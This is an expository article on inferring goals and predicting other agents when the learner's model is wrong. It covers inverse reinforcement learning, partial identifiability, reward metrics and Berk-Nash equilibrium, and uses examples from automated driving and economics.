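# Learning from the Behaviour of Other Agents When the Model Is Wrong

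## The inference problem and the ways its model can be wrong

Learning from the behaviour of other agents means using what an agent does to work out what it wants, what it will do next, or how best to act alongside it. The observing agent is called the learner, and the agent it observes is called the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstrator means to teach anything. Economists study the problem as revealed preference, and in computer science it arises in robotics, game playing and automated driving. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace it back to the early years of game theory and to "fictitious play", a 1951 procedure in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. They define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and predicts the agent's next action,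 its goal, or its class of behaviour, such as "aggressive" or "defensive".

Any such function depends on assumptions about the demonstrator and its surroundings. If an assumption is false, the learner can reach wrong conclusions no matter how much it observes.

### A car, a bus and a prediction

In early 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, injuring nobody. The car had to move left within a wide lane to get round an obstruction, and the bus was coming up behind. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, the car pulled out at 2 mph and struck the side of the bus, which was going straight ahead at 15 mph; the test driver had expected the bus to yield and did not take the wheel. The software had made the same prediction. Claims Journal (2016) quotes Google's monthly report, in which the company imagined that the bus driver had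 "assumed we were going to stay put". If Google's guess is right, the car and the bus driver each had a model of the other, and both models were wrong.

Here the car is the learner and the bus driver is the demonstrator. The car must infer from a few seconds of motion whether the driver will slow down.

### Policies, rewards and games

The standard formal setting for one agent is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state s (here, the positions and speeds of the vehicles), the agent takes an action a, and the transition dynamics give the probability of each next state. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each transition. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.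 Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A policy can also be described by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action. This is often convenient because J(π) is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies.

With several agents the setting becomes a Markov game. Each agent i has its own reward function, and the next state depends on everybody's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone:

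J_i(π_i, π_others) ≥ J_i(π′_i, π_others) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i.

The Nash gap of a set of policies is how much an agent could gain by changing only its own policy, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

Driving can be modelled this way fairly naturally. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, reduces a motorway cut-in to a game between two drivers, where one chooses whether to cut in or stay and the other chooses whether to yield or maintain speed. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) model a much richer game in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They gave every vehicle a cost function with terms for speed, lane keeping, effort, following distance and predicted conflicts, and fitted ten parameters per vehicle to recordings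 of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves, and say explicitly that they are not claiming drivers solve games.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner sees a policy, or samples of behaviour from it, and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour was optimal. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because the learner can infer nothing about goals from behaviour without a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how goals produce behaviour.

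Most of the literature uses one of three, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard models. Under optimality, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q(s, a). A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

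where the sum runs over all available actions b and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose that keeping going is worth one unit more to the bus driver than slowing down. With β = 1 the driver keeps going 73 per cent of the time, with β = 3 about 95 per cent, and with β = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its choice at each step, where entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, but its Q-values reflect the agent's own future randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they might miss. The direct train may well be the better plan for someone who expects to make occasional mistakes.

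### Noise, partial identifiability and misspecification

Suppose the car's designers have watched four bus drivers in this position, and three kept going. The estimated rate is 75 per cent, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 400 drivers, the standard error would be about 2 points. This kind of error is sampling noise, which more data reduces.

The rate alone does not determine how strongly the driver prefers to keep going. Under the Boltzmann model, odds of three to one mean that β times the advantage of keeping going equals the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The data fix this product but not its factors, so a consistent driver with a slight preference can behave exactly like an erratic driver with a strong one. Song's game has the same ambiguity, and the fitting procedure absorbs the rationality parameter into the reward weights. The general problem is called partial identifiability,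 meaning that several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

The simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward function that gives every state the same number. Every policy is then optimal, so, as Martin points out in a lecture on IRL, a constant reward explains any behaviour. A less trivial example is positive affine rescaling, which replaces R with cR + d, where c > 0. This changes the value of each policy from J to cJ + d/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of policies, and so the optimal ones, unchanged. How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows β, a constant reward predicts only random behaviour, and doubling a non-constant reward makes the demonstrator favour the best actions noticeably more. Adding a constant to the reward still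 doesn't change the behaviour.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, this ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the learner uses the inferred reward in the original environment, but that nothing guarantees a safe transfer to a new one. A similar problem arises in the Washington data. Khakpour and colleagues could not determine how much weight drivers put on avoiding predicted conflicts, because the crossing vehicles in the recordings stayed far apart. The median predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres, and at 9 metres the conflict term is only about 1 per cent of its peak. More recordings of traffic this widely spaced would hardly help. Yet when the researchers simulated much tighter encounters, raising that weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43 to 12 per cent.

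Misspecification means that the true process lies outside the set of possibilities the learner considers. In Skalse and Abate's notation, a behavioural model is a function f from reward functions to policies. If the demonstrator's policy comes from a different function g, the learner observes g(R), where R is the true reward, and settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). R′ need not resemble R. Suppose that many of the bus drivers kept going because they never noticed the car. A learner that assumes every driver saw it will conclude that they would rather risk a collision than lose two seconds. Watching a thousand more drivers will only make the learner more confident in this conclusion, because with more data a learner tends to settle on whichever of its false hypotheses predicts best.

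### Four assumptions behind one prediction

The unnoticed car illustrates one way a model can be wrong about how goals produce actions, but there are others. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL methods assume people are neutral towards risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and behavioural research contradicts both assumptions. A model can also leave out reaction time. Khakpour and colleagues modelled each driver as responding to where the other vehicles had been a moment earlier, and the fitted delay had a median of 1.31 seconds. Without this delay, a researcher could mistake a driver who noticed late that a gap was closing for one who does not mind small gaps. The measured benefit was modest, though. Including the delay lowered the fitting error from 0.93 to 0.88 metres among interacting drivers, and an average delay brought no significant gain on vehicles that the researchers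 had held back for testing.

The learner also needs an accurate model of how the environment works. Buses take longer to stop than cars, so if the learner assumes that a bus can brake like a car, it will infer that a driver who could not stop comfortably did not want to stop. The Washington recordings did not include the phases of the traffic lights. About 90 per cent of the squared prediction error was along the vehicles' paths, meaning that it was error in timing, and Khakpour and colleagues attribute part of it to the lights. Such mistakes can be serious, because Skalse and Abate proved that even mildly wrong transition dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

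The learner also has to model how the agents respond to one another, such as whether a bus driver will react to the car's indicator or has already decided what to do. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) bases its forecast of "yield or pass" on the future plans of the other vehicles as well as on past motion. The forecast also affects what the learner observes. In an example from *Dynamic Inference* (2021), a car predicts that the vehicle behind will not yield, so it slots in behind that vehicle without attempting to cut in ahead. It therefore never finds out whether the prediction was right.

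A model's assumption about how other agents respond can be easy to miss. In three of Song's four models, cutting in has the same value to the first driver whether or not the other driver yields. The probability of yielding therefore cancels out of the first driver's calculation, and the apparent game is just one driver choosing between two options. Under those equations, a record of who cut in provides no information about the second driver's payoffs.

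Khakpour and colleagues tested this assumption by coupling the same vehicles in three ways: as self-interested players in equilibrium, as independent planners who treat everyone else's path as fixed, and as a team minimising the total cost. The fitting errors were 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres respectively, so fit alone gives a modeller little reason to choose between them. When the models had to predict vehicles left out of the fitting, given only their routes, the errors were 7.45, 7.78 and 7.77 metres. Most of the equilibrium model's advantage came from vehicles with another vehicle nearby. The difference is real but small next to an error of more than seven metres, and there may be no single right way to couple the vehicles. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measured interactions in recorded traffic and found vehicles acting simultaneously, in sequence and in stable leader-follower order.

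The last assumption concerns which strategies a partner might use. A learner often has a list of candidate types and tries to infer which one it is facing. Google's repair after the crash took this approach. The Journal's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* reported that the software would from then on treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic. This helps with buses, but not with a driver who speeds up on seeing an indicator, if no type on the list behaves that way. Albrecht and Stone point out that a list can also hide other assumptions, for instance that partners never randomise, that they never change their behaviour as they learn, or that several partners choose independently of one another. A model can also be too narrow if it gives every partner sensible average parameters. When Khakpour and colleagues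 gave every simulated driver in a group the group's mean parameters, the simulation reproduced 81 per cent of the recorded spread in vehicles' average speeds. Giving each simulated driver parameters fitted to a real driver raised that to 92 per cent.

### What counts as success

How much these errors matter depends on what the learner is for. If the aim is to recover the demonstrator's true preferences, say so that a machine can act on that person's behalf, the inferred reward has to be right in situations the person never faced. Skalse and Abate contrast this with imitation, where a false reward does no harm as long as it helps reproduce the behaviour.

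Prediction requires only the right probabilities, but the choice of accuracy measure still matters. Song reports overall accuracy above 75 per cent for the best cut-in models, but a rule that always predicted "stay" would do about as well, because the driver stayed in lane in 78.5 per cent of the samples. The results for the cut-ins themselves are more informative. At best, 51 per cent of the predicted cut-ins were real, and the models caught 49 per cent of those that happened.

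Acting well is a further standard, distinct from predicting accurately. If the car's payoff is 1 for pulling out ahead of a bus that yields, −100 for pulling out ahead of one that does not, and 0 for waiting, it should pull out only if the probability of yielding exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. An estimate of 60 per cent when the true probability is 90 per cent is far off but does no harm, because the car waits either way. If the true probability is 98 per cent, an estimate of 99.5 per cent is much more accurate, but it leads the car to pull out when it should wait.

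### Robustness and its price

A robust method tries to limit such losses without knowing which model is true. It starts from an uncertainty set U, a collection of models, partners or reward functions that the learner cannot rule out, and applies a minimax objective: choose the policy π whose worst result over the set is best. If J(π, m) is the value of π when m is the true model, the rule is to maximise, over π, the minimum of J(π, m) over all m in U. (Skalse and Abate use "robust" in a related sense, for a behavioural model that still leads to an acceptable reward function when a particular other model generated the data.)

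In the example, a car that allows for any probability of yielding between 95 and 100 per cent evaluates pulling out at the bottom of the range, where it is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and waits. If the range is narrowed to between 99.5 and 100 per cent, the worst case is worth about +0.5, so the car goes. The decision therefore depends on where the lower bound is set. Too narrow a range brings back the original problem, while a very wide one means the car never pulls out. Albrecht and Stone describe the same drawback of planning for the worst case in chess programs, which traditionally assumed a perfect opponent. Researchers recognised that real players have weaknesses, and that a program which knew them could do better than minimax play.

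Waiting is also not always worth zero. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026. Most seem to have been other drivers' fault, but when a Waymo car did make a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious. One car that had strayed onto a freeway through a routing error stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swung round it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. This is one reporter's reading of the company's crash reports, and it does not show that the cars were following a minimax rule. But it does show that an uncertainty set covering only the vehicle ahead would leave out the risk from vehicles behind.

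## What a learner converges to when no hypothesis is true

When observations are independent draws from a single distribution, the false hypothesis that predicts best, and on which a learner therefore tends to settle, is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If p(y) is the true probability of observing y, and q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ, then

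D(p ‖ q_θ) = Σ_y p(y) ln[p(y) / q_θ(y)].

The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive if they differ. Berk proved in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that minimise it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) cites a 1982 paper by White for the equivalent result about maximum likelihood. Statisticians call the best-fitting hypothesis the KL projection of the truth onto the learner's model.

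Both results come from averaging. With enough data, the average log-likelihood of θ approaches Σ_y p(y) ln q_θ(y), which is a constant minus D(p ‖ q_θ), so the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. A Bayesian learner multiplies its odds between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio after every observation, so its log odds for θ₁ over θ₂ grow on average by D(p ‖ q_θ₂) − D(p ‖ q_θ₁) per observation. The prior only sets the starting odds, so it eventually stops mattering if it gave the better hypothesis some weight.

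### A partner who matches neither hypothesis

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round, and the learner considers only two possibilities, 0.8 and 0.3. The divergences are

D(0.5 ‖ 0.8) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223,

D(0.5 ‖ 0.3) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087.

The log odds in favour of 0.3 rise by about 0.136 per round on average. If the learner starts with even odds, the expected log odds after 50 rounds are about 6.8, or odds of about 900 to 1 for a false hypothesis. If a joint project is worth joining only when the partner cooperates more than 40 per cent of the time, this learner will stay out of a project it should join.

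Luck still plays a large part at 50 rounds. Each cooperation shifts the log odds by 0.98 towards 0.8, and each refusal shifts them by 1.25 towards 0.3. The learner favours 0.8 after 50 rounds if it has seen at least 29 cooperations, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. After 500 rounds, the chance that it favours 0.8 falls to about 0.3 per cent. A learner that tracks partners with a fixed list of types likewise settles on a wrong type when the partner's real strategy is missing from the list.

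The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence can differ from the one closest in numerical value. A partner who cooperates 55.5 per cent of the time is slightly nearer to 0.8 than to 0.3, but the learner still converges to 0.3, because KL divergence favours 0.3 whenever the true rate is below about 56.1 per cent. KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that gives a low probability to something that happens often, and the 0.8 hypothesis gives refusals a probability of only 0.2, when this partner refuses 44.5 per cent of the time.

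The penalty is infinite if a hypothesis gives zero probability to something that happens. Esponda and Pouzo describe a learner choosing between two actions, A and B, whose true success probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. One of its two hypotheses is that A never succeeds and B succeeds with probability 3/4. The other is that both succeed with probability 1/4. A single success with A eliminates the first hypothesis, so the learner must then believe that B succeeds with probability 1/4, however often it sees B succeed. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases from their main results by requiring that every hypothesis have close neighbours that give every possible event positive probability.

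### When several hypotheses fit equally well

Berk's theorem does not determine what happens when two hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence from the truth. If the partner cooperates half the time and the learner considers only cooperation rates of 0.3 and 0.7, the two divergences are equal and the log odds follow a random walk. After 55 cooperations in 100 rounds, the odds favour 0.7 by about 4,800 to 1, and after 45 they favour 0.3 by the same margin. The learner can be very confident in one hypothesis at almost any moment and still switch to the other later.

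When the hypotheses form a continuum and the tied ones make identical predictions, the outcome of a tie is more orderly. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that a Bayesian's belief then concentrates on the explanations that need the fewest exact coincidences, adjusted for how exactly each coincidence must hold. In his example, a worker tries to explain a poor career by her ability q and her circumstances c, each between 0 and 1. Her model fits the data perfectly if q = 0, whatever c is, and also at a single point where her ability is positive and her circumstances exactly cancel it. She comes to believe that she has no ability (q = 0).

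This is because many more hypotheses lie close to the first explanation. The share of the worker's possible (q, c) pairs that come within a small loss ε of a perfect fit shrinks like √ε around the line q = 0, but like ε around the single point. As a result, her odds in favour of blaming herself grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations, even though the two explanations always predict equally well. Jin also finds that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation she converges to.

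### When the learner's own choices shape the data

So far the learner has only observed. A learner that also acts can change the data it sees, so there is no single true distribution to project onto. A different strategy produces different data, which may favour a different hypothesis, and under that hypothesis another strategy may look best. Esponda and Pouzo define an equilibrium in which the learner's strategy is best under its hypothesis, and the data that strategy produces favour the same hypothesis.

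Leaving out private signals, the definition works as follows for each player. Start with a strategy σ, which chooses action x with probability σ(x). Given how the other players behave, each action leads to an observable consequence y with some true probability Q(y | x). Each hypothesis θ in the player's model gives its own probability, Q_θ(y | x). The fit of θ is then a KL divergence weighted by how often the player takes each action:

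K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

The player's belief may include only hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ), and every action played with positive probability under σ must be a best response to that belief. A set of strategies that meets both conditions for all players is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium has the same optimality condition but requires the beliefs to be correct. An action with σ(x) = 0 drops out of the sum, so the data limit what the player believes about it only through the model.

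The stag hunt, a standard coordination game, shows how much a learner can lose in such an equilibrium. Two hunters who both go for stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 regardless, and a hunter who goes for stag alone gets nothing. Suppose the partner sees the learner's choice first and always matches it, which is the partner's best reply. Stag then earns the learner 4 and hare earns 3. But the learner assumes that the partner chooses stag with some fixed probability q, whatever the learner does. It therefore values stag at 4q and hunts stag only if q is above 3/4.

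Let s be the fraction of rounds in which the learner hunts stag. The partner hunts stag in exactly those rounds, so

K(s, q) = −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q),

and this is smallest at q = s. The learner's best estimate of its partner is simply its own record. If it always hunts hare, it concludes that q = 0 and continues to hunt hare. If it always hunts stag, it concludes that q = 1 and continues to hunt stag. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, and there is a third at s = 3/4, where the learner is indifferent. At the two extremes the weighted divergence is zero, so the false model predicts everything the learner sees, and no test of fit would reveal the error.

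A learner that starts with a 70 per cent estimate that the other agent will hunt stag, held with the weight of ten earlier observations, hunts hare in the first round. After ten rounds in which both agents hunt hare, its estimate falls to 35 per cent. It loses one unit in every round from then on.

Some of this is an ordinary failure to explore. Even a learner with a correct model might never try stag, and never find out how the partner would respond. Economists call such an outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, because the players' beliefs agree with everything they observe but may be wrong about what they haven't observed. A learner with separate estimates for the two cases would discover from one attempt at stag that the partner may follow. But the misspecified learner can try stag in 5 per cent of rounds, earn 4 each time, and still conclude that q is 5 per cent and that stag is worth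 0.2. It would have to try stag in more than three-quarters of rounds before its estimate made stag look worthwhile.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and see an influence that does not exist. Esponda and Pouzo model an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so feedback has no effect. If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest, criticised students will on average do about 0.8 standard deviations better the second time, and praised students about 0.8 worse, purely through regression to the mean. An instructor whose model leaves out regression to the mean will attribute both changes to the feedback. In equilibrium the instructor criticises some good performances too, and as the damage to the instructor's reputation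 from unfair criticism goes to zero, he or she criticises everybody.

A false model can also be harmless if it gives the right value for the quantity that the decision depends on. Esponda and Pouzo consider a taxpayer who faces a progressive tax but believes that the marginal rate is constant. If she fits a straight line with an intercept to her tax bills, and the random part of her income is normally distributed, the slope equals the true average marginal rate at her own level of effort, and she works the right amount. If she instead assumes that tax is proportional to income, she mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate and works too much.

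### Whether learning reaches an equilibrium

The case for Berk-Nash equilibrium as a prediction rests on a model in which the same players play a game repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior that gives some weight to every part of its own model, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever looks best in the current round. Small random shocks to payoffs ensure that a slight change in belief changes behaviour only slightly. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' strategies converge with positive probability, the limit must be a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with these shocks.

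The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour converges. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenue of 68 or 20. It believes that demand at price x is a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. These ranges exclude the line through the true points, which has a = 42 and b = 4. If the firm always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which implies that charging 10 would raise revenue to 100. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line implies that charging 2 would earn more. The firm therefore cannot settle on either price.

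The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the firm charges 2 with probability 35/36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. Under this belief, the firm expects to earn about 66.7 at either price. It expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price and actually sells 2, but it charges that price so rarely that the error has little effect on the fit. The firm loses only about 1.3 out of 68. In other problems, behaviour may cycle. Jin shows that cycles can persist even when the model contains the truth, because the learner's preferred explanation can change with its action.

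Esponda and Pouzo also prove a partial converse. A given equilibrium can be reached from some prior if the players make optimisation mistakes that vanish over time and all the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions in use. This guarantee is fairly weak, since the modeller can choose a prior that already favours the equilibrium. A 2021 paper by Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack gives a more useful criterion. As Jin summarises it, an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is a strict best response to every belief that the best-fitting hypotheses allow. In the stag hunt, always hunting hare and always hunting stag both pass this test.

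### When a false model wins

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised September 2025) shows when learners with false models lose out to learners with correct ones. The population consists of two groups with different models. Members meet at random and can see which group an opponent belongs to. They fit their model to the data from all their matches by minimising KL divergence, and respond optimally to their beliefs. A resident model is evolutionarily stable against an entrant if its followers' true payoffs are at least as high as the entrants' whenever the entrants are a small enough minority.

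An entrant with a wrong model can do better than one with a correct model in a game, though not in a decision problem, where payoffs do not depend on the opponent. For example, suppose two firms each choose a quantity, and the market price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output, on average. If both firms have a correct model, each produces 4 and earns 16. If an entrant instead believes that output depresses the price only half as much as it does, and estimates the overall level of demand from prices, it produces 6. Its opponent, which has a correct model, cuts back to 3, so the entrant earns 18 and the opponent earns 9. The entrant's data do not contradict its model, because its low estimate of demand exactly offsets its error about the slope.

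The entrant profits because its error commits it to producing a lot, and the other firm sees this and produces less. If nobody could tell which group an opponent belonged to, the advantage would disappear, at least when there is only one possible game. The advantage is also in income, not accuracy, so it doesn't help a learner trying to understand its opponents.

A fixed false belief could achieve the same commitment in a single game. He and Libgober show that the ability to learn matters when players face several different games. In one of their examples, two games are equally likely, and correct learners succeed with probability 0.3 in the first and 0.4 in the second. An entrant considers two false hypotheses, and under both of them the opponent's action is irrelevant. The entrant finds that a different hypothesis fits each game, and succeeds with probability 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in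 the second. No entrant with a single fixed belief can beat the correct learners in this example.

Learning also makes a model's success depend on how common it is. He and Libgober construct an investment game in which a false model does worse against every kind of opponent while it is rare, but better overall once it is common. With one set of payoffs that meets their conditions, two low investors get 2 each and two high investors get 2.5 each. When a high investor meets a low one, the high investor gets 0.5 and the low investor gets 3. Correct learners always invest low. Learners with the false model overestimate the return on joint investment, especially when their data come from matches with low investors. While they are rare, they therefore invest high against correct learners and get 0.5. When they are common, most of their data come from one another, so their error is smaller, and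 they invest high among themselves but low against correct learners. They then earn 2.5, while a correct learner among them earns 2.

The two groups can also coexist. In a centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop, and the total payoff grows by g with each continuation, but a player who continues just before the opponent stops loses ℓ compared with stopping. Two players with correct models stop at once and get nothing. Some players instead assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn, and so they continue almost to the end. In a game with K turns, the stable share of these players is

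1 − ℓ / (g(K − 2)),

as long as that share is above one half. With ten turns, g = 1 and ℓ = 2, it is 75 per cent. The result depends on selecting the equilibrium with the most continuation, and on payoffs that allow both players to gain. He and Libgober also analyse a version in which a player gets nothing whenever the opponent stops, and there the correct model earns more at every population share. Their framework takes the competing errors as given, so it can predict which would survive but not which would arise.

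### Players who distrust their own models

None of the learners so far suspects that its model is wrong. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies players who do. Each player has a set of conjectures about how others behave, and treats them as approximations. In the simplest case, with a single conjecture q, the player values an action a at

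min over p of [U(a, p) + λ D(p ‖ q)],

where U(a, p) is the expected payoff of a if the others behave according to p. The player considers every alternative p, including those far from the conjecture, but KL divergence makes distant ones count for less. A small λ means little trust in q, and a very large λ brings back ordinary expected payoffs. A player with several conjectures combines these values in a further step, which reflects its attitude to not knowing which conjecture is best. In equilibrium each player responds optimally by this criterion, and holds only conjectures that its feedback cannot rule out.

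Some familiar equilibria disappear when players distrust their conjectures. The ordinary simultaneous-move stag hunt has a Nash equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, because stag and hare are then both worth 3. With λ = 1, a player who knows the true probability values stag at only about 1.3, because errors in the conjecture affect the value of stag but not of hare. The player therefore prefers hare, and the mixed strategies are no longer an equilibrium. Formenti shows that mixed Nash equilibria in general need not remain equilibria under the cautious valuation, and defines a robust Nash equilibrium as one in which every action in use remains optimal under that valuation at the correct conjecture. Such equilibria exist if the measure of distance between conjectures is continuous.

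Formenti also finds that more informative feedback shrinks the set of action profiles that can be self-confirming, but more distrust does not necessarily enlarge it. In earlier work, players trusted that one of their conjectures was right but were unsure which. There, more aversion to uncertainty sustains more equilibria when players observe their payoffs. Formenti recovers that pattern only by adding an assumption about how players measure distance between conjectures.

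Distrusting its model doesn't help a learner whose partner matches its choices. With λ = 1, a distrustful learner hunts stag only if it puts the probability that its partner will do so at about 97 per cent or more, compared with 75 per cent for a learner that trusts its model. If both start at 90 per cent, the trusting learner hunts stag, sees its partner follow, and keeps earning 4. The distrustful learner hunts hare, sees its partner do the same, and lowers its estimate. Its caution protects it against a partner who might abandon the stag, but its losses come from wrongly assuming that the partner ignores what it does.

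## Wrong assumptions about how goals produce actions

A false model of how a partner's goals produce its actions can fit the partner's behaviour perfectly and still lead a learner to infer the wrong goals. A learner that only needs to predict the partner can still use whichever hypothesis fits best. Skalse and Abate worked out which false models are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and how large the errors from a false model can be in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

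### Measuring the error in a reward

As before, the learner assumes f, the demonstrator follows g, and the inferred reward R′ and the true reward R satisfy f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ lies within a distance ε of R. They also require that the error stay within ε when f is correct, that f be able to explain every policy g can produce, and that f and g differ somewhere. This is a worst-case definition, so f fails if even one pair of R and R′ is more than ε apart.

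Euclidean distance is a poor way to compare rewards. Suppose a customer repeatedly picks one of three cafés, worth 3, 2 and 1 to her. An estimate of 30, 20 and 10 correctly ranks everything she might do, but is about 34 away from the true values. An estimate of 1, 2 and 3 reverses her preferences, but is only about 2.8 away.

Skalse and Abate instead use a STARC metric, which first removes the parts of a reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Another is redistribution, which changes how an action's reward depends on the next state without changing the action's average reward. The metric replaces each reward function with the one that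 has the smallest Euclidean norm among all those that differ from it only in these two ways, then divides the result by that norm. The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the Euclidean distance between their standardised versions.

For the cafés, the procedure amounts to subtracting the average and rescaling. The estimate of 30, 20 and 10 is at distance 0 from the truth, and the reversed estimate is at distance 1, the maximum. An estimate of 2, 3 and 1, which swaps the two best cafés, is at distance 0.5, as is an estimate that rates all three cafés equally.

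The STARC distance also limits how much harm can come from using an inferred reward. If someone switches to a policy that scores at least as high under R′ as the old one, the loss under R is at most the product of a constant, the STARC distance, and the gap between the best and worst policies under R.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate prove a general result for behavioural models under which two rewards produce the same policy only if they rank all policies the same way. Such a model is ε-robust exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some other reward within ε of the true one. The result applies to the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, but not to the optimality model, because two rewards can share their optimal policies and rank the rest differently.

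The condition is hard to apply directly, but Skalse and Abate's 2023 results are easier to interpret. They test whether the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies the same way. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the first test if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and the best actions with the highest probability. It passes the stricter test only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though the demonstrator's rationality parameter β may differ from the one the learner assumes.

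The two tests give different results in the café example. Suppose the customer goes to her favourite half the time and to each of the other two a quarter of the time, however much she prefers one of those two to the other. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the favourite is worth 0.69 more than either alternative, and that the alternatives are equally good. It identifies the favourite correctly, but it can't choose between the other two for her when the favourite is closed. The STARC distance is about 0.26.

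Maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators can fail even the first test. They may prefer a suboptimal action that leaves room for later mistakes, like the traveller who takes the slower direct train. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality may then conclude that the direct train is the best plan for a traveller who makes no mistakes. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy ranks policies correctly only if its sole error is in the weight α on entropy.

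The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. A learner that uses it assumes that whatever the demonstrator does is optimal, so if the demonstrator acts suboptimally, the learner infers a reward under which that behaviour is optimal.

### Policies that are almost right

Skalse and Abate show that a behavioural model that predicts nearly the right policy is guaranteed to lead to nearly the right reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property when STARC measures the distance between rewards. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy, which is true of both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum-causal-entropy models.

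The difficulty comes from demonstrators who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, a bus driver who gains 0.01 by keeping going does so 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who loses 0.01 does so 49.75 per cent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, with a STARC distance of 1 between them. Yet a learner would need about 160,000 observations of the first driver to place that driver's rate two standard errors above 50 per cent, and a tiny bias in the behavioural model would reverse the conclusion no matter how much data the learner had. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because a driver who values the two actions at 10.01 and 10 behaves exactly like the first driver.

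In this example the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. If a machine acts for the nearly indifferent driver and gets the preference backwards, the driver loses only 0.01 and may not care. STARC still counts this as the worst possible error because it measures the loss relative to the most the driver could gain or lose, which here is also 0.01.

### A wrong discount factor

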